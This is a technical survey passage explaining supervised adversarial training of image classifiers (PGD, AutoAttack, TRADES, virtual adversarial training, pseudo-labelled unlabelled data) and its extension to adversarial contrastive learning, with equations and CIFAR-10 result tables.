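# Supervised and self-supervised adversarial training: how they are related

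## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and contrastive learning

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. An algorithm alters each training picture so that the network does badly on it, the network learns from the altered picture, and the cycle repeats. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures and fail by naming the wrong class. This version is called supervised adversarial training. From 2020, several groups adapted the method to contrastive learning, which needs no labels, and their version is called self-supervised adversarial training.

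### The attack and its budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, by no more than a small fixed amount, to raise the model's loss. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image classifiers fail with changes that a person could hardly see. They found each change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also make a second network trained on different images fail. Researchers still study this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with two pictures that look identical to a person. A network correctly classifies the first as a panda but gets the second wrong.

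Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for setting the budget pixel by pixel. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer over a smaller difference than that. They therefore capped the largest change to any single value in the image, which is called the max norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm, of the change.

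The usual cap on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Each photograph holds 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of them at once, but none by more than 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The pictures within the cap form the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 around the original. Eight steps is more than the argument about file precision justifies, so the figure is a convention. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used such balls as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better measures to future work.

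Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call the set of inputs within the budget the threat model. If $f_k$ is the score that a classifier gives to class $k$, and $x$ is a picture that it correctly places in class $y$, then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

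The last condition only keeps $z$ a valid picture, with its $d$ values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the damage to many small changes adding up. A unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the products. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with $n$ even when the cap $\epsilon$ is fixed. With 3,072 inputs and a cap of 8/255, the sum moves by about $96m$.

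### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big], \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change to the picture. The loss $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces.

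No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_x \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x^t), y) \big) \Big).$$

For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size $\alpha = 2$ on the 0-to-255 scale, starting from a random point within the cap of $\epsilon = 8$ on the change to each value. Suppose that one value in the original picture is 120 and the random start has put it at 125. If backpropagation gives a positive gradient of the loss with respect to this value, raising the value raises the loss, so the step moves it to 127. The size of the gradient doesn't affect the step. A second step in the same direction would reach 129, but the cap allows at most 128, so the projection $\Pi$ sets it back to 128. Each step adjusts the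 other 3,071 values by the same rule. After seven steps, training updates the network's weights once in the ordinary way, using the altered picture and its original label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced earlier, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating the weights with the loss gradient at the attacked picture if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. They found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

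### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget, since a stronger attack may cause errors on pictures the network classified correctly under a weaker one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unchanged pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Because the same network can score so differently, a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack.

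Croce and Hein found two reasons why even PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. The first is the fixed step size, which each researcher has to choose and which strongly affects the result. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any decision or making the network more robust. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy, but adding other attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

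Those other attacks belong to AutoAttack, a set of four that Croce and Hein assembled, with the same settings for every network. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss built from the margin between the correct class and another class, divided by a difference between the network's scores so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

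Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The model credited to Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well on their own network but poorly on some later defences. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack, but it became the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

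### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning makes a training task out of the data itself, so nobody has to label the data. The relevant kind here is contrastive learning, and its usual reference point is SimCLR. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which combines parts that mostly existed already.

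SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two views of each by random augmentation, which crops and resizes the picture, distorts its colours and blurs the result. Two views of one picture form a positive pair, and the $2(N-1)$ views of the other pictures serve as negatives for both. An encoder turns each view into a feature vector, a small network called a projection head maps this to a second vector, and the loss compares the second vectors. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

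The loss is a form of InfoNCE, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), by Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals. Let $g$ be the encoder together with its projection head, and let $\mathrm{sim}$ be the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a view $x$, its positive $x^+$ and its negatives $x_m^-$,

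$$\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(x^+))/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(x^+))/\tau\big) + \sum_m \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(x_m^-))/\tau\big)} .$$

This is again a cross-entropy. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the positive when it has to pick it out from among the negatives. (Some later papers, among them Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, leave the first term out of the denominator.)

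The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to $x$. If two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to $x$, the more similar one carries 69% of the weight on negatives at $\tau = 0.5$ and 98% at $\tau = 0.1$. In one set of runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues got the most accurate features at $\tau = 0.1$ and less accurate ones at 0.05 and 0.5.

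The choice of augmentations matters just as much, because it determines what the encoder can ignore. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one picture tend to share a distribution of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about what they show. Distorting the colours prevents this. Strong colour distortion raised the accuracy of SimCLR's features from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%.

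### What to maximise when there is no label

The only part of the PGD step that needs a label is the gradient, because it is taken of the cross-entropy at the label $y$. For an unlabelled picture, one could assign a pseudo-label with a model or a clustering algorithm and carry on as before. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) addressed this problem differently in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. In their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), the attack maximises the contrastive loss, so that the network confuses the altered picture with some other picture.

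Jiang, Chen and colleagues made the same choice that year in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020). They reasoned that networks are fragile partly because small changes to the input cause large changes in the features. Contrastive learning already trains features to stay similar when the input changes, so it can be extended to adversarial changes.

The new target changes what the network learns to resist. Two photographs of different dogs count as negatives for each other, so an attack that makes one dog resemble the other raises the contrastive loss, but it may not harm a classifier that only has to answer "dog". Luo and colleagues make the general point that contrastive training is about separating individual pictures while the later test is about separating classes, so robustness in the first task might not carry over fully to the second.

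### Testing an encoder that has never seen a label

An encoder trained without labels outputs features rather than classes, so measuring its classification accuracy requires adding a classifier trained with labels. Linear evaluation, which *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) describes as a standard protocol, freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its features. The largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet under this protocol, matching a supervised network of standard size.

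Work on robustness uses three protocols. In the first, the linear layer learns from clean images, so any robustness must come from the frozen features. In the second, the layer learns from adversarial examples, which researchers make by using class labels to attack the encoder and linear layer together. The third, adversarial fine-tuning, unfreezes the encoder and runs supervised adversarial training on the whole network, starting from the weights learned without labels. In all three, the attack in the final test uses the true labels.

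Luo and colleagues applied the three protocols to RoCL and to a network that had gone through supervised adversarial training. These are their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Protocol | Encoder | RoCL | Supervised adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear evaluation, clean examples | frozen | 26.12% | 46.23% |
| Linear evaluation, adversarial examples | frozen | 29.69% | 47.00% |
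| Adversarial fine-tuning | retrained | 45.02% | 48.96% |

The gap shrinks from 20 points in the first row to four in the last. Most of that improvement probably comes from the fine-tuning, since supervised adversarial training can supply robustness that the encoder lacked. Results from Jiang and colleagues support this: under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, their adversarially fine-tuned network reached 49.36% when it started from random weights and 52.82% when it started from their label-free encoder. A good result after full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the encoder itself is robust, and the first protocol is the most demanding of the three.

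### One method or two

Luo and colleagues observe that supervised and self-supervised adversarial training share the same min-max scheme and differ mainly in the loss inside it. Both losses are cross-entropies over a softmax, and later work derived both from a single model. The right answer is a class assigned by a person in supervised training and a second view of the same picture in self-supervised training, where the wrong answers change with every batch. The shared form of the equations is not enough to tell whether these are two methods or one method with two choices of target. If they are one method, robustness against confusing pictures should bring robustness against confusing classes, and something other than the missing labels must explain the large gap in the first row of the table.

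## Supervised adversarial training and the first uses of unlabelled data, 2014–2019

The first adversarial training methods used an image's label twice, once to generate the attack and once to score the network's prediction on the attacked image. By 2019 several groups had found that much of this process needs no label and that unlabelled images can replace most of the labelled ones, though all of their methods still used some labels.

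### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and attacked pictures together. If $x'$ is the picture that FGSM makes from $x$, they minimised

$$\tfrac12\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \tfrac12\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big),$$

and they made new attacked pictures at every update, so that the attacks always suited the current network. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a similar mixture, but their slower attack made experiments expensive. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% at a cap of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise of the same size did almost nothing: two networks trained on it still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples wrong.

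Goodfellow and colleagues wanted more than robustness from the method, and presented it largely as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network do better on new data. Training on attacked digits also lowered the error on clean ones, from 0.94% to 0.84%. They compared the method to training in which the network selects new points for a person to label, except that a simple rule copies each label from a nearby point instead. This rule relies on the assumption that a picture's class stays the same within the budget, which is just as reasonable for a picture whose class nobody has recorded.

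Training on FGSM examples stops working at larger perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that the network then overfits to the narrow set of examples that a single step can produce, performs poorly on clean images and has no resistance to PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead and dropped the half of the loss computed on clean images. PGD training requires a larger network. Small networks that could learn from clean digits predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples. Their best MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

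### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked picture in two ways. Either it already misclassified the clean picture, or it classified the clean picture correctly but a boundary between classes runs close enough for the attack to cross. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this for two classes as an exact sum:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}} .$$

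$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the error on clean pictures, and $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter so that the network gets them wrong.

Lowering either a classifier's error on clean inputs or its error under attack can raise the other. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, because an attack can always move the input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

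Counting mistakes gives no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both errors with smooth upper bounds. The labels disappear from half of the loss at this step. The boundary error covers only pictures that the network classifies correctly, and checking that takes a label. The bound drops the condition and covers every picture whose answer an attacker can change, whether or not the answer was right. For many classes, the resulting loss, called TRADES, is

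$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big) \Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, the stability term, relative to the first, the classification term.

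Suppose that a network gives a clean picture a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat", and that an attack moves these to 60% and 40%. If a person has labelled the picture "dog", the classification term is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the label is "cat", it is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. The stability term is $0.9\log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$ in both cases, and it would be the same if the picture had no label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss therefore suits semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training data have labels, since more unlabelled pictures give a better estimate of the stability term. (Later work on energy-based models reads it as a consistency term between two versions of one picture.)

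The attack inside the loss needs no label either. It uses PGD to maximize the divergence, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence is at its minimum at $x$ and its gradient there is zero.

Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES reached 56.61% under twenty steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the published network of Mądry and colleagues. The loss accounts for only part of that gap. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) retrained the older method on a deeper network with TRADES's shorter training schedule, reaching 52.93%. They also ran a stronger attack, MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. The retrained network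 scored 47.10% under this attack and TRADES scored 52.58%, which suggests that the new loss adds about five points.

### Virtual adversarial training

The stability term is older than TRADES. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) defined an adversarial direction without labels, as the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the network's own prediction. Their method, VAT, adds the size of that change in prediction, computed on both labelled and unlabelled inputs, to the ordinary classification loss.

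They found the direction differently, though. If $r$ is the change to the input $x$, the divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $x + r$ and its gradient are both zero at $r = 0$. For small $r$, the divergence is therefore approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives at $r = 0$. Among changes of a given length, this is largest along the dominant eigenvector of $H$. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes how power iteration finds that vector by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by $H$ and rescaling the result. VAT adds little computation, since it needs at most two extra forward and backward passes through the network to approximate the gradient of its loss.

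Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on clean images when labels are scarce, and they reported the best semi-supervised results of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A rough attack, computed with a single round of power iteration, was enough for that purpose, but robustness requires a stronger one. Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT to the max norm by giving it one FGSM step, and compared it with the same loss under ten steps of PGD. With 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the ten-step version's robust accuracy was 6.4 points higher.

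### Why robustness might need more data

Interest in unlabelled pictures grew out of a result about sample size. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in a simple model of data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the input is a point in $d$ dimensions,

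$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\mu\|^2 = d .$$

If $\mu$ is a vector of ones, every coordinate of $x$ is the label plus noise. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ may grow like $\sqrt d$, so when $d$ is large a single coordinate carries little information about the label, but all of them together carry a lot.

A simple classifier averages the labelled examples, $w = \frac1n \sum_i y_i x_i$, and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. With one example this is $w = yx$, the classifier that *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) uses to explain the result. On a clean test point, the $d$ coordinates add up to a signal of about $d$ in favour of the correct label, while the noise is of order $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. When $\sigma^2$ is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt d$, the noise stays well below $d$, and one labelled example is enough for 1% error.

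An attacker who moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each weight is 1 plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $n = 1$ and a large $\sigma$, the sum is of order $\sigma d$, so the attack lowers the score by about $\epsilon\sigma d$, which cancels the signal once $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise in the weights, and the attack stops working when $n$ reaches the order of $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

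This calculation covers only one way of learning, but Schmidt and colleagues showed that no algorithm or type of model does much better. Any method needs at least a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate that with fewer examples the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is close to that of random guessing.

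It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. Carmon and colleagues called the Gaussian model the only known formal example of such a gap, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on image collections and suggested that it explains at least part of the difficulty. One sign of it is that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues could fit the robust task but generalised poorly. According to Uesato and colleagues, it correctly classified nearly 100% of attacked training pictures but only 46% of attacked test pictures.

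### Pseudo-labels in place of labels

Unlabelled pictures are far cheaper to obtain than labelled ones. In 2019, two groups independently proved that the extra examples in Schmidt's model do not need labels. Uesato and colleagues showed that one labelled example and a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1%. Their procedure builds a classifier from the labelled example, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest, and averages the pseudo-labelled points as before.

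Many of the pseudo-labels will be wrong, but the method still works because it averages the points, and a point with the wrong sign cancels one with the right sign. The average is $\gamma\mu$ plus noise, where $\gamma$ is the share of right pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. Errors therefore shorten the vector but barely change its direction, and only the direction affects the answers. In the proof by Carmon and colleagues, $\gamma$ may be as low as $1/6$, which means that 58% of the pseudo-labels are right. The bound then has a constant of 288, compared with 4 in the bound for labelled data, though such constants are often loose. Irrelevant data are a bigger problem than wrong pseudo-labels. If only half of the unlabelled points belong to the two classes, the method needs four times as many points in total.

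Uesato and colleagues then tried two losses on real photographs. The first, online targets, is the stability term of TRADES computed on unlabelled pictures. They generated the attacks against the network's current top prediction, which worked better than maximising the divergence directly. For the second, fixed targets, they trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, used it to pseudo-label the rest, and ran supervised adversarial training on the result. Their best method adds the two losses.

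They named the approach "unsupervised adversarial training", which is misleading because the method is semi-supervised and requires a labelled set. In later papers on contrastive learning, the same phrase means training an encoder without labels.

For CIFAR-10 they kept the labels of 4,000 training pictures and removed them from 32,000 others. Carmon and colleagues ran a comparable test on SVHN, which comes with 73,000 core training pictures and 531,000 easier extra ones. Both groups also trained with the true labels of the added pictures, which shows directly how much the labels were worth. Robust accuracies, under PGD-type attacks of twenty or more steps, were as follows:

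| Study and data | Budget | Labelled pictures alone | With unlabelled pictures added | With the same pictures, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (4,000 + 32,000) | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN (1,000 + 60,000) | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN (73,000 + 531,000) | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

In the first row, the unlabelled pictures raised accuracy by 21.6 points, or 94% of the 23.0 points that labelled ones would have added. The paper's figure of "over 95%" seems to come from dividing the accuracies instead of the gains. Accuracy fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and to 47.7% with 1,000.

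In their most informative experiment, Uesato and colleagues deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse. They trained the pseudo-labelling classifier on different numbers of pictures, from 500 to 20,000, so its error ranged from 48% down to 7%. Robust accuracy hardly changed as this error rose from 7% to 23%, and even at 48% the method beat training on the labelled pictures alone by 6.3 points. Clean accuracy in ordinary training was much more sensitive, dropping by 0.78 points for each extra point of error in the pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues explain the robustness results by saying that the network mainly learns to be stable from the unlabelled pictures, and can do so even when the pseudo-labels are wrong. This explanation fits the numbers well but remains a hypothesis.

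### Half a million pictures from the web

People chose CIFAR-10's images to fit ten classes, so even without its labels the dataset is more curated than unlabelled data usually are. Both groups therefore used 80 Million Tiny Images, the uncurated web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

In Carmon and colleagues' method, robust self-training, a standard classifier is first trained on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Their classifier reached 96.0% clean accuracy. They used it to pseudo-label 500,000 web images, then trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. Under a PGD attack that they tuned against their own model, the new network was 62.5% accurate, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. The extra images did not improve robustness without the adversarial loss. Ordinary self-training on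 the same data gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. An adapted version of VAT, given the same images, did little better than training without them, and robust self-training beat it by three to six points.

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound, so a second experiment by the same group, which measured guaranteed accuracy, is useful additional evidence. They trained with random noise instead of attacks and, at test time, took the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture. A theorem guarantees, up to a small statistical error, that no change within a certain size alters this answer. With changes capped at 2/255, the guaranteed accuracy was 63.8% with the web pictures and 58.6% without them.

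The gains reported by Uesato and colleagues are harder to attribute to the added data. Their 106-layer network reached 56.30% robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, almost four points above TRADES, but with 34 layers, the depth of the TRADES network, the lead was 0.77 points. Adding more images could also reduce robust accuracy, which fell from 53.35% to 48.99% when the set grew from 200,000 to 500,000 images, probably because the larger set contained more images outside the ten classes.

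Both methods rely on labels in more ways than their reported label counts show. Uesato and colleagues tuned their training schedule on a separate validation set taken from the labelled data. Carmon and colleagues found that 8,000 labels were enough to beat fully supervised training on 50,000, but they had first selected their 500,000 unlabelled web pictures using a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. Both methods also needed a fixed list of classes before they could use the unlabelled pictures.

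### Predicting rotations

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, kept the same labelled pictures but gave the network a second task that needs no labels. They rotated pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle, using a small extra output layer that shares the classifier's features.

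Both tasks use attacked pictures. If $x'$ is the PGD example, $R_r$ a rotation by angle $r$ and $h_\theta$ the rotation output, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \frac12 \cdot \frac14 \sum_{r} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(h_\theta(R_r(x')), r\big).$$

During training the attack maximised the rotation loss as well as the classification loss, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the rotation loss made little difference and that the benefit came from the rotation task itself. At test time the attack targeted only the classifier. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracies were the same under a 100-step attack as under a 20-step one, and a gradient-free attack did not reduce them further. They suggest that the rotation task helps because a network can often identify a class from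 texture but needs shape to tell which way up an animal is.

The rotation task added only 1.22 points on top of TRADES, perhaps because the two methods partly do the same thing and a network already trained for stability has less to gain. The study also depends on labels more than the others do, since every training picture has one. Still, it was an early case in which a self-supervised loss on adversarial examples made a classifier more robust, and the remaining step was to remove the classification loss.

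### What the last labels were for

These methods would have failed without the loss on labelled data, because the stability term has a trivial solution. A network that gives the same prediction for every image has zero divergence under any attack. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the best classifier approaches this constant prediction as the weight on the stability term grows.

Uesato and colleagues ran into the same problem on photographs. In runs where training could adjust the predictions on both the clean and the attacked version of an unlabelled picture, the network learned to give all classes equal probability on these pictures, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. They avoided this either by using pseudo-labels or by treating the clean prediction as a fixed target during each update. The problem did not arise on labelled pictures, because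 the classification term penalises a constant answer.

The Gaussian model requires even less label information. The unlabelled points form two clouds, and Carmon and colleagues mention that principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, can also exploit this. A single label is then enough to determine which cloud is $+1$. Photographs do not separate into classes so neatly, so a method without labels needs some other way to stop the network from treating all pictures alike, such as the negatives in contrastive learning.

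## Adversarial training on a contrastive loss, 2020–2021

In 2020 several groups replaced the classification loss in the first stage of adversarial training with a loss that needs no labels. They pre-trained an encoder on inputs perturbed to increase this loss, then used labels to fit or fine-tune a classifier. The earliest of these studies used older self-supervised tasks, such as predicting rotations, and contrastive versions followed within months.

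### Attacking older self-supervised tasks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used three tasks. Rotation is the angle-prediction task that Hendrycks and colleagues had added to supervised training. In Jigsaw, the network receives a picture as shuffled patches and predicts the permutation. In Selfie, it receives a picture with patches missing and chooses the right patch for a given gap. Each task is a classification problem with a known answer, so supervised adversarial training applies almost unchanged. PGD perturbs the picture to maximise the cross-entropy on the angle, permutation or patch, and the network trains on the perturbed picture.

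They then moved the first three blocks of the pre-trained network into a CIFAR-10 classifier, gave the remaining layers random weights and ran supervised adversarial training on the whole network. For comparison, they did the same after ordinary pre-training, with no attack on the self-supervised task. Robust accuracies under 20-step PGD were as follows (the paper prints the budget as 8/225, probably a misprint for 8/255):

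| Pre-training | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Ordinary | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |

Pre-training raised robust accuracy by two to four points, but making it adversarial contributed little. Compared with ordinary pre-training, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points for the Selfie task and lowered it by 0.6 and 1.3 points for the other two tasks. Fine-tuning took 46 to 50 passes through the data after adversarial pre-training, compared with 99 from random weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues presented this speedup as a main benefit of adversarial pre-training, but fine-tuning took only 45 to 60 passes after ordinary pre-training.

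The attack during pre-training made the encoder somewhat robust. With the three blocks frozen and the other layers trained on clean pictures, robust accuracy was 18.22% for Rotation, 6.30% for Selfie and 2.68% for Jigsaw. Training the other layers adversarially instead raised these figures to between 33% and 45%, but those layers include a whole block of the network and could supply much of the robustness themselves. Fine-tuning every weight on clean pictures reduced robust accuracy to 0% for all three tasks.

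The three fine-tuned networks had partly different weaknesses. PGD examples made against the Selfie network fooled it on 49% of test pictures but the other two on only 39%. Averaging the predictions of all three raised robust accuracy to 54.64%, the study's best result, but required training three networks.

*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) also found that self-supervised pre-training is a better starting point for adversarial training than random weights. But adding a self-supervised loss during adversarial training improved neither robustness nor accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a gain of more than five points from their rotation task, so the benefit of adding a self-supervised task may depend on the set-up.

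### One training step on the adversarial InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning has no fixed list of answers. To attack it, Kim and colleagues put the InfoNCE loss inside the min-max problem of supervised adversarial training. If $t$ and $t'$ are two random augmentations, $x$ is a picture and $x_m^-$ are views of other pictures, their basic objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(t(x)+\delta;\; t'(x),\, \{x_m^-\}\big) \Big].$$

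One training iteration has three stages.

1. **Make the views.** As in SimCLR, each picture in a batch gives two augmented views, $v = t(x)$ and $v' = t'(x)$, and the views of the other pictures serve as negatives.

2. **Attack the loss.** PGD alters $v$ while the weights of the network stay fixed:

$$v^{i+1} = \Pi\Big(v^i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{v^i}\, \ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}(v^i;\, v',\, \{x_m^-\})\big)\Big).$$

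The projection $\Pi$ keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the augmented view $v$, not of the original picture.

3. **Update the encoder.** One ordinary training step on the attacked view then adjusts the encoder and projection head to lower the loss.

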